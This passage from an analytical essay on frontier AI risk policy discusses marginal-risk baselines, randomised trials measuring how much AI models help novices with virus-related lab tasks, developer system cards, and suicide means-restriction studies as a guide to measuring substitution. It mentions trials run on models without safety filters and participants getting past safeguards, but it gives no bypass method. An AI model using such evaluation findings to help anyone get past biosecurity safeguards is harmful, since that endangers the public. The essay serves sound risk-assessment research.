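These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Real increases vary, some models mainly help people whom earlier models already helped, and defences improve. But the rule sets no limit on the total increase. It is also easy to get round, because a company whose model would add 20% can release it in four stages that each add less than 5%.

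This gradual erosion is the "boiling frog" problem, and companies are aware of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues. The Forum also holds that safety frameworks are most useful for risks where a model does more than offer a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. If existing tools include recently released models, this criterion could allow risk creep.

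Erosion can also happen suddenly, because when one company abandons a safeguard, every competitor whose policy refers to rivals may relax at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would keep companies from undercutting each other without end, but they could still all settle just above the least careful one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that erosion could even start before anyone has done anything wrong. If the comparison may include models that rivals are expected to release, each company can behave recklessly because it predicts that the others will.

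### Does marginal risk excuse dangerous conduct?

Some critics reject the whole approach. They argue that "others are doing it too" is no defence for endangering people's lives, and that a company that invokes marginal risk is using other companies' recklessness to justify its own. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe a worker who develops a fatal disease after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

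Defenders can reply that comparisons with what already exists are normal in safety regulation. European transport regulators, for instance, use the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones, so safety cannot decline. But a company that compares itself with its least careful rival is using the worst existing practice as its standard.

Marginal risk is worth measuring because absolute risk is very hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them, whereas a trial can show whether one tool helps people more than another. But the difficulty of measuring absolute risk does not make that risk acceptable, so a small marginal risk is not enough reason to proceed. Other industries decide first how much risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts their explicit methods for doing so with practice in frontier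 AI, where companies mostly rely on capability thresholds.

Anthropic replies that a company that stops alone may only give the lead to someone worse. If that is true, going ahead could be the less harmful choice, but the situation would still be dangerous. Anthropic accepts this, and promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is small. The critics and Anthropic both think that the risk depends on what all developers do together, and that comparing two of them cannot show whether that risk is tolerable.

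### A fixed date beside a moving one

The obvious remedy is to report two figures for each release. Under the 5% rule in the example, the tenth company would state that its model adds 5% to the risk from the models already available, and that total risk has risen 63% since the chosen date. The first figure helps the company decide about its own model, and the second shows everyone else how much the industry as a whole has raised the risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they are using, and that they prepare to bring total risk down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

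A limit on the fixed-date figure would stop the gradual rise. With a ceiling of 50% above the starting level, the ninth release would be the first to breach it. But the ninth company would bear the whole burden of a rise that eight earlier releases had contributed to, and if it alone respected the ceiling, the tenth company would go ahead anyway. The ceiling works only if it binds every company, so the fixed-date figure is most useful to governments.

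The date matters too. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline can include GPT-4, so the same model could show considerably more uplift against OpenAI's. Neither choice is wrong, but readers comparing the two companies' results have to account for the difference.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time. Companies retire old models, though researchers can keep copies of open-weight ones. Participants change too, since people who join a study in 2026 and receive only the tools of 2021 may have spent years using chatbots. If they have learned relevant skills that way, the comparison group will do too well and the study will understate what AI has added since 2021. If they have forgotten how to search without a chatbot, the study will overstate it.

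## Measuring what users can do in controlled trials

Once researchers have chosen a baseline, they can measure uplift directly. They give one group the AI model and another only the baseline tools, set both the same task, and compare how many people succeed. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

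The researchers recruited 153 novices in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. If keen students use chatbots more and also work harder in the lab, comparing users with non-users would attribute the effect of the students' effort to the chatbot.

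The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks, research papers and videos, but the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them, or email or message anyone for advice. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with goals to reach but no instructions. The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus and used low-risk materials.

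Two couriers collected the participants' samples and mixed the groups together, so the staff who scored them did not know which group a sample came from. A scorer who expects AI to help might otherwise score a borderline sample from the AI group too generously. The researchers compared the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks, a measure they had registered before the trial began. They counted everyone they had randomised, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. If discouraged people had left one group more often than the other, excluding them would have made that group look better than it was.

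### Nine completions

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The *P* value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of the nine completions in the AI group about 76% of the time.

Nine completions are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to show a statistically significant benefit, a rate more than two and a half times as high.

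The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates in the two groups, 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a benefit that isn't there, and 1.282 corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting one that is. The planned rates give 72 people per group, close to the number in the trial. But detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17%.

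Before the trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues report forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group, so a gain of 15 points is very unlikely. But the interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25, so AI could still have doubled a small chance of success.

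More people succeeded at single tasks, so comparisons on those tasks are a little more informative. The core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
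| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture came closest to a clear result (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant (*P* = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because having AI may have affected who kept attending and the researchers didn't adjust for testing several tasks.

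Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI raises success on a typical task of this sort about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

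The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. In cell culture, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The models seem to have helped people start and get partway, but the trial was too small to show whether this would lead more people to finish.

### Why novices gained more at a computer

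A study by Scale AI, a company that supplies and tests training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming problems in biology, some with a 13-hour limit. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

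On two tests of virology and human pathogens, the novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet, 28% to 22% and 41% to 31%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, which may have lowered their scores.

The two studies measured different things. A computer-based task ends when the participant submits the right answer, and the models often had that answer. On several of the tests, a model working alone scored higher than novices using models. In the laboratory, a participant who has the correct answer still has to carry out the work, and failing at one core task means failing on the main measure.

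The models may also have helped mainly by finding information. On one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared, with novices scoring 53% with AI and 58% without it. This result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. If it is correct, a misuser who already has a good written guide gains less from AI than one who starts from a search engine.

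Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the usual explanation for the weak laboratory result, was only part of the problem. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. They found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had made bench work look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, but many of the 56 had requested several candidates at once.

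Twelve out of 29 is 41%, while 12 out of 56 is 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper bound on the success rate at the bench, because nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. They also found that the models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial therefore probably understates what novices could do with current models.

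Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, calling inexperience in the laboratory weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The Active Site trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group taught themselves cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But very few participants completed the three core tasks, which suggests that the basic skills are much harder to combine than to learn one at a time.

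### Trials by AI developers

Until recently, developers published very few trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers, and only Anthropic had reported a trial by July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had a version of its model without safeguards, and an outside firm graded the plans. Studies by RAND and OpenAI in 2024 also focused on written plans and finding information.

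Anthropic has since tested people with much more training. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, includes Anthropic's trial of how well PhD-level biologists could write a virology protocol. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of that card, the average score rose from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the most capable version of the assistant. People who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people who used Claude Opus 4.6. Few trials attempt this second comparison, which shows how much a new model adds to an older one. But both comparisons measure written protocols, and the Active Site trial shows how much can go wrong between a protocol and a finished sample.

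Anthropic's conclusions have become less reassuring with each generation of its strongest models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm. It still placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty".

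An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with this conclusion based on the public evidence but finds that evidence thin. The judgement about experts depends largely on subjective work by perhaps fewer than ten people, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, so one unusually able or sceptical expert could change the conclusion. The reviewers ask Anthropic to enlist more experts and to let outsiders check the risk assessment.

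Other recent evidence has no comparison group. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights evaluations from OpenAI's November 2026 card. In these, the model works alone to predict the results of unpublished experiments, devise computational methods and carry out simulated laboratory work. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, scientists tested a model's proposed changes to a standard laboratory procedure, and the best combination was 79 times as efficient as the original. This shows that AI can improve real laboratory work, but to measure uplift, OpenAI would also have needed a group of scientists trying to improve the procedure without the model.

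### Novices or experts

There is a good argument for testing experts before novices. Doubling a novice's tiny chance of making a biological weapon still leaves a tiny chance, while an expert may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge that a model could supply. Experts are also more likely to be able to make something new, for which no one has published instructions. If this argument is right, AI will make some experts dangerous before it makes many novices dangerous, and trials with novices will reveal the problem late. A developer can be more confident about one group than the other. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited for people who otherwise lacked the ability to make such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up experts.

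The argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 experts and 1,000 novices would try to cause some harm, and that a model raises the experts' chance of success from 10% to 25% and the novices' from 0.1% to 0.5%. The model then adds three successes among the experts and four among the novices. Zhang and colleagues have this in mind when they warn that AI is letting more people use specialist knowledge. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try. For new kinds of weapon, where novices have practically no chance with or without help, I find the case for testing experts hard to dispute.

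Averages over novices can also hide the people who matter most. In the internet group of the Active Site trial, 14 people succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production. Five people did both, whereas only one or two would have if the two successes had been unrelated. A few capable people evidently account for much of the success, and a trial that selected for general ability could measure more precisely how much AI helps them.

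Trials with experts are harder to run, as Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, explains in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

A trial can be smaller if its participants are experts. If 40% of them can complete a task unaided, the sample-size formula gives about 50 people per group to detect a rise to 68% with AI. A comment on *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post about the Active Site trial, similarly suggests that about 100 experts would probably be enough for random assignment to even out differences in ability.

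### Safeguards, training and ageing models

Hong and colleagues used models without safety filters, so their trial measures what someone could do after getting past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, so their trial measures what an ordinary customer can do. About 90% of their participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a biology student might also ask. A model that answers them could still refuse an openly harmful request.

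Researchers could test the effect of safeguards in a randomised trial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable, while Mythos is for approved organisations. If participants were randomly assigned to use Fable or Mythos for the same task, the difference in success would show how much the safeguards hinder users.

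Training in how to use a model also affects the result. Active Site gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups, so that the groups would not differ in training. Yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model identify what went wrong. In the Scale AI study, models alone scored 49% on one molecular biology test, while novices using models scored 25%. These findings suggest that participants got less out of the models than a practised user would. However, participants in the Active Site trial who used AI more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much. Researchers could settle this by giving part of the AI group several weeks of coaching.

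Models also become outdated before a trial's results are published. According to Righetti, four frontier models came out during the eight-week Active Site trial. The researchers gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as each was released, so the result averages over a changing set of tools. Keeping the set fixed would give a cleaner estimate, but of an older model. Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models.

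Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology test, and took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. The plan works poorly for open-weight models because it relies on the developer still being able to strengthen a model's safeguards after a worrying result.

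A trial can also make the task easier than in real life. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous process. If AI is little help with those parts, the trial could overstate its effect on the whole undertaking. It could understate the effect if AI is especially good at planning and buying.

### A third group with an open-weight model

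The Active Site and Scale AI studies both compared AI access with internet access alone, so neither shows how much a commercial model adds beyond what an open-weight model already provides. Measuring that requires a trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and the best open-weight model, and one with the internet and the commercial model.

In the previous section's invented example, 2% of people wrote working malicious software with the internet alone, 10% with the best open-weight model and 12% with the new model. The 12% would be a direct estimate of *pₐ* (success with the tool) and the 10% of *pₛ* (success with its substitute), a difference of two percentage points.

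Detecting small gaps requires very large trials. By the same formula as before, detecting the difference between 2% and 12% takes about 110 people per group, but detecting the difference between 10% and 12% takes about 4,200. With 110 per group, the confidence interval around the two-point gap would be roughly −6 to +10 points. A developer could truthfully report no significant difference from the open-weight model, even though its own model might have nearly doubled the success rate.

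It is better to decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, and to call the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies below it. If the limit were three points, a trial with 110 people per group could not show equivalence. Researchers can narrow the interval by counting partial progress as well as completions, or by having each person do many short tasks, some with each model. Ten participants in the Scale AI study similarly worked both with and without AI. Neither solution is perfect, because progress on short tasks may not predict success at a long one.

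The researchers must also decide who installs the open-weight model. If they install it themselves, the trial measures how useful the model is to someone who already has it running. If participants have to find and install it, some will fail, and *pₛ* will be lower. Having participants install it is closer to what a misuser would face after losing access to a commercial model, unless someone offers the open-weight model through a website.

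Adding a group costs less than running another trial. Righetti notes that most of the costs are fixed and that giving people another model is straightforward once the researchers have recruited them. The open-weight group would also be useful in future trials, because giving the same saved model to new participants makes it easier to separate changes in the participants from changes in the models.

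### Who would try and who would give up

An ordinary trial doesn't measure how many people would try to cause harm or how soon they would give up. How soon they give up depends on commitment as well as skill. Active Site, for example, paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions.

AI may affect persistence as well as skill, since more people in the AI group started the tasks and they generally got further before stopping. If a model also keeps would-be misusers from giving up, researchers who look only at success rates could underestimate its effect on real harm. They could study this by telling volunteers that they may stop at any time without losing pay, and recording how long people in each group continue. But volunteers have little reason to care about the outcome, whereas a fraudster might need the money.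 Studies of what people did when they actually lost access to a means of doing harm provide better evidence.

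## Measuring substitution after a means is removed

When a government bans a toxic pesticide, everyone in the country loses a means of suicide at once, including people in distress who would never join a trial. Most death registers record the method, so researchers can count how many fewer people died by the restricted method and how many more died by others. Nobody keeps such complete records of AI misuse, so suicide research is a better place to learn how to measure substitution.

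Countries don't ban pesticides at random, so deaths may change after a ban for other reasons, such as a recession or better treatment for depression. Researchers therefore have to estimate how many deaths there would have been without the ban, from the restricted method and from all other methods.

### Three designs applied to one ban

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pesticide suicides fall from 8 per 100,000 people in the year before a ban to 3 five years later, while suicides by all other methods rise from 12 to 14. In a direct comparison of the two years, the rise of 2 offsets 40% of the fall of 5. But some of that rise might have happened without the ban. For simplicity, assume that pesticide suicides would have stayed at 8 without the ban, so the only uncertainty is how suicides by other methods would have changed.

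An *interrupted time series* uses the country's own past. Researchers fit a line to the years before the ban, extend it past the ban, and measure how far the actual figures depart from it. A common version is

*Yₜ* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*Dₜ* + β₃(*t* − *T*)*Dₜ* + error,

where *Yₜ* is the suicide rate in year *t*, *T* is the year of the ban, and *Dₜ* is 0 before the ban and 1 from then on. The old trend is β₁, the immediate jump is β₂ and the change in slope is β₃. The key assumption is that the old trend would have continued. If suicides by other methods had been rising by 0.3 a year, they would have reached 13.5 without the ban, so the ban accounts for only 0.5 of the rise. The design goes wrong if something else that affects suicide happens at about the same time as the ban.

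*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in the country with the change in a place that had no ban. If suicides by other methods in a neighbouring country rose from 10 to 11 over the same years, the ban's effect is

(14 − 12) − (11 − 10) = 1.

The two countries can have different rates, but researchers have to assume that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the ban. They call this assumption *parallel trends*. They can check whether the rates moved together before the ban, and if they did, that supports the assumption but cannot prove it. A recession that affects both countries equally cancels out in the comparison, but a recession in only one of them can bias the estimate.

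A *synthetic control* replaces the single neighbour with a weighted mix of several unaffected countries. Researchers choose weights *wⱼ*, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the mix track the country as closely as possible before the ban. In symbols, they minimise

Σₜ (*Y*₁ₜ − Σⱼ *wⱼYⱼₜ*)²

over the years before the ban, where *Y*₁ₜ is the rate in the country with the ban and *Yⱼₜ* is the rate in unaffected country *j*. Suppose the best mix is 60% of the neighbour and 40% of a third country, where suicides by other methods rose from 15 to 16.5. The mix matches the country's 12 before the ban, and afterwards it stands at 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 16.5 = 13.2, so the ban accounts for 0.8. The assumption is that a mix which tracked the country before the ban would have gone on tracking it. This is easier to believe after a match of fifteen years than after one of three. Researchers can also pretend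 that each unaffected country had introduced the ban. If many of them show gaps as large as the real one, the real gap may be chance.

| Basis for comparison | Other methods without the ban | Rise due to the ban | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year before | 12.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| The country's earlier trend | 13.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| The neighbour's change | 13.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| The weighted mix | 13.2 | 0.8 | 16% |

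The last two designs also require that the restriction not affect the comparison places, and displacement violates this. Suppose a city puts a barrier on one bridge and researchers use another bridge across town as the comparison. Deaths at the first fall from 10 a year to none, and deaths at the second rise from 10 to 14 because four people went there instead. Difference-in-differences gives −10 − 4 = −14, a reduction of 14 deaths a year, although the barrier prevented only six. Researchers would make the same mistake if they compared an AI company that had restricted its model with the rival its users had moved to.

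Few suicide studies meet these standards. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) covers 62 studies of restrictions on pesticides, gas, vehicle exhaust and medicines. Most considered the earlier trend in some way, but only four used an interrupted time series analysis.

### What to count, and for how long

Researchers have to count deaths by the restricted method and deaths by all methods, whatever the study design. They need the total to detect substitution, and the method-specific count to avoid crediting the restriction with changes it did not cause. South Korea banned a widely used pesticide in 2012. In Lim and colleagues' figures, pesticide suicides fell by 2.6 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2013, but all suicides fell by 4.6. Something else must also have been reducing suicide, and a researcher who looked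 only at the total would have attributed to the ban nearly twice the reduction it could have caused. The two declines were closer with Sri Lanka's later bans. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell by 4.3 per 100,000 and all suicides by 4.0, which implies that a rise in suicides by other methods offset about 7% of the decline.

Data on non-fatal attempts help explain such results. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, hospital admissions for poisoning rose between 2004 and 2010, from 328 to 463 per 100,000 men and from 270 to 421 per 100,000 women. Over the same period, the share of pesticide admissions that ended in death roughly halved. Fewer people died even though more reached hospital. In the formula for harm averted, at least part of the gain came from a lower chance of death per attempt, not from people giving up the attempt.

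Deaths have to be counted over an area wide enough to include the places where people might go instead. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) cites Australian research in which more than 70% of the people who died at such locations had lived over 5 km away. A count limited to the surrounding streets would miss anyone who then chose a different place near home. For an AI tool, the equivalent area is every platform where someone could do the same thing.

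The count also has to run long enough, although a longer count picks up more unrelated events. In Taiwan, the conclusion depends on the last year counted. Lin and Lu (2011), in *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan*, found that suicides by poisoning fell by more than 70% between 1983 and 1993, as the government restricted pesticides and fewer people worked in farming. Suicides by the main alternative also fell, and the only hint of switching was among men aged 25 to 44. But from 1991 to 2005 suicides by nearly every method rose, and by 2010 the overall rate was higher than in 1987. A study that stops in 1993 finds no substitution, while one that runs to 2010 might wrongly attribute the rise to the restrictions when it had other causes, such as growing unemployment. Lin and Lu say they chose the earlier years because people used fewer methods then, which is a fair reason.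 Still, it is safer to fix the period in advance, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the data can choose one that gives the result they want.

National totals can also hide switching within particular groups. Lin and Lu list six earlier studies, from Australia, the United States, Canada and England, that found substitution in some part of the population, usually men or young people. For example, a reanalysis of the years when household gas became safer in England and Wales found that a rise in overdoses among women and younger men partly offset the fall in gas deaths.

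### Pesticides and household gas

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, December 2025) is an umbrella review, or a review of reviews. It covers 20 reviews, which together draw on 179 separate studies from 32 countries. Fourteen of the 20 reviews looked for displacement or substitution.

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality. The rating reflects how carefully the reviewers worked, not how well the restrictions worked. A review needed only two serious lapses to get this rating, usually failing to register a plan in advance and failing to list the reasons for excluding each study. Some of the reviews appeared before the main registry for such plans existed. The underlying studies are a separate concern because nearly all are observational, and Steeg and colleagues did not assess all 179 themselves.

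The evidence is strongest for pesticide bans. In the better studies, bans cut pesticide suicides by 28–61% and all suicides by 7–45%. The second range is lower partly for a reason that has nothing to do with switching:

fall in all suicides = share due to the method × fall in the method × (1 − offset).

If pesticides account for 40% of suicides and a ban halves those deaths, total suicides fall by only 20% even if nobody switches to another method. To estimate how much substitution offsets the ban's effect, researchers need the method's share of suicides before the ban, as well as the percentage falls in suicides by that method and in all suicides.

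Lim and colleagues found that bans reduced deaths more often than licensing did. In 1972 Britain began to require an occupational licence to buy one concentrated pesticide, yet deaths from it rose from between five and ten in 1971 to 30 in 1977. Licensing leaves the product in farms and sheds, where many people can presumably still get it.

The evidence on household gas is harder to interpret. Suicides by gas fell in all 13 countries for which Lim and colleagues could calculate a change. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not clearly change in three. The increases ranged from about a quarter to two-thirds. The eight countries count England and Wales separately, although the two share one set of figures.

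Those increases are not a measure of substitution. For five of the places, Lim and colleagues give both gas suicides and all suicides, and a crude offset follows by subtraction:

| Place and years | Fall in gas suicides per 100,000 | Change in other methods | Crude offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 1954–1965 | 1.88 | −2.17 | below zero |
| England and Wales, 1962/63–1970/71 | 8.65 | +0.65 | 8% |
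| Scotland, 1962–1975 | 4.00 | +3.06 | 77% |
| Netherlands, 1962–1973 | 1.36 | +3.42 | 251% |
| Belgium, 1968/72–1978/81 | 0.61 | +5.93 | 972% |

In Belgium, suicides by other methods rose by almost ten for every gas suicide that disappeared. Even if everyone who would have died by gas had died in another way, they would account for only about a tenth of the rise, so most of it must have had other causes. The Swiss figure is an equally poor measure of substitution, because some people there may well have switched methods while something else was reducing suicide overall. The estimate also depends on which years are compared. The table implies a 5% rise in suicides by other methods in England and Wales, but Lim and colleagues found a 28% rise when they compared the year before the change with the tenth year after it.

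Lim and colleagues suggest that the increases reflect wider trends, since cars and toxic sedatives were becoming more common in the same decades. This is plausible but does not rule out substitution, because people can switch only to what is available.

They also tested for substitution across 29 restrictions at once. If every death prevented had reappeared under another method, a graph of the two changes should have a slope of −1. They found −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that the changes in other methods were coincidental. The test is weaker than it looks. Their line predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in other methods, and the other methods varied much more. The middle half of the changes covers a range of 3.87 deaths per 100,000 for other methods but only 1.57 for the restricted ones. With so much unrelated variation on the horizontal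 axis, the slope would be shallow even if everyone switched. If those ranges are a fair guide to the variances, complete substitution would give a slope of about

−(1.57/3.87)² = −0.16,

which lies inside the interval. The better evidence against complete substitution comes from places such as Sri Lanka and England, where the restricted method was common enough for the total to fall with it.

### Barriers at bridges

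Barriers allow a closer look at displacement, because researchers can count deaths at the protected site and at the sites nearby. Ten of the reviews in Steeg and colleagues' collection cover barriers at bridges, cliffs or railway platforms, but these ten share only 22 studies. A standard measure of such overlap is the *corrected covered area*,

(*N* − *r*) / (*rc* − *r*),

where *c* reviews cite *r* different studies *N* times in all. It is 0 if no two reviews share a study and 100% if every review includes every study. Here it is 35%, which means that the average study appears in about four of the ten reviews. Their agreement is worth much less than ten separate confirmations.

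The most cited figures come from *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013), which pooled nine studies of barriers, safety nets and road closures. Suicides at the protected sites fell by 86% (95% interval 79% to 91%). At other sites in the same cities, suicides by the same method rose by 44% (15% to 81%). Across all sites in those cities, suicides by that method fell by 28% (13% to 40%).

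The 86% fall and the 44% rise are measured from different numbers of deaths, so subtracting one from the other would not give the net effect. In the studies that counted deaths at both protected and other sites, deaths at the protected sites fell from about 3.4 a year to 0.5, while deaths at the others rose from 2.8 to 3.6. The increase of 0.8 deaths a year elsewhere offset about 27% of the 2.9 decrease at the protected sites, by this crude calculation.

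Even that may be too high, because much of the rise came from an early study of a bridge in Toronto. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* recounts that the researchers first found a 63% increase in suicides at nearby bridges. With more years of data, they found a 20% decrease instead. They attributed the early rise to news coverage of bridge suicides at the time.

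Steeg and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which combined seven studies of suicides at other sites. The rate after the barriers was 1.46 times the rate before, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 2.54. Because the interval includes 1, the review describes this as no significant increase. The best single estimate is still a rise of 46%, slightly more than the 44% that Pirkis and colleagues found, so the result does not rule out displacement. The two results differ in statistical significance only because the NICE interval is wider.

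The interval around the ratio is far too wide to show that displacement is small. With the death counts from Pirkis and colleagues, a 46% rise in deaths at other sites would mean an offset of about 43%. At the lower end of the interval, deaths at other sites fall slightly. At the upper end, the offset is about 145%, so the barriers would lead to more deaths than they prevent.

Too and colleagues, including Pirkis, have since pooled 16 studies of restrictions, among them the longer Toronto series. For nearby sites of the same type, they estimate a ratio of 0.99 (0.72 to 1.38), which is better evidence that people do not simply move to a similar site nearby. For sites of a different or unspecified type, the ratio is 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58). These sites had about 12 deaths a year in the average study, so a 19% rise would be more than two extra deaths a year, compared with about four prevented at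 the protected sites.

Suicides by the same method fell by 23% (8% to 35%) across all sites combined, or nearly five a year. That is at least as many as the barriers prevented directly, so large displacement to other sites is unlikely. These calculations are rough, because not every study supplied every count and most did not adjust for population growth. Too and colleagues conclude that the displacement argument is probably false. Their evidence supports this fairly well for movement between sites, but much less well for switching to another method.

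Studies that find a benefit may also be more likely to be published. *Comparing Different Suicide Prevention Measures at Bridges and Buildings* avoids this problem by covering every Swiss bridge with a high number of suicides, including those where the measures barely worked. Suicides at protected sites fell by about 72%, less than the 86% in the pooled studies but still a large effect.

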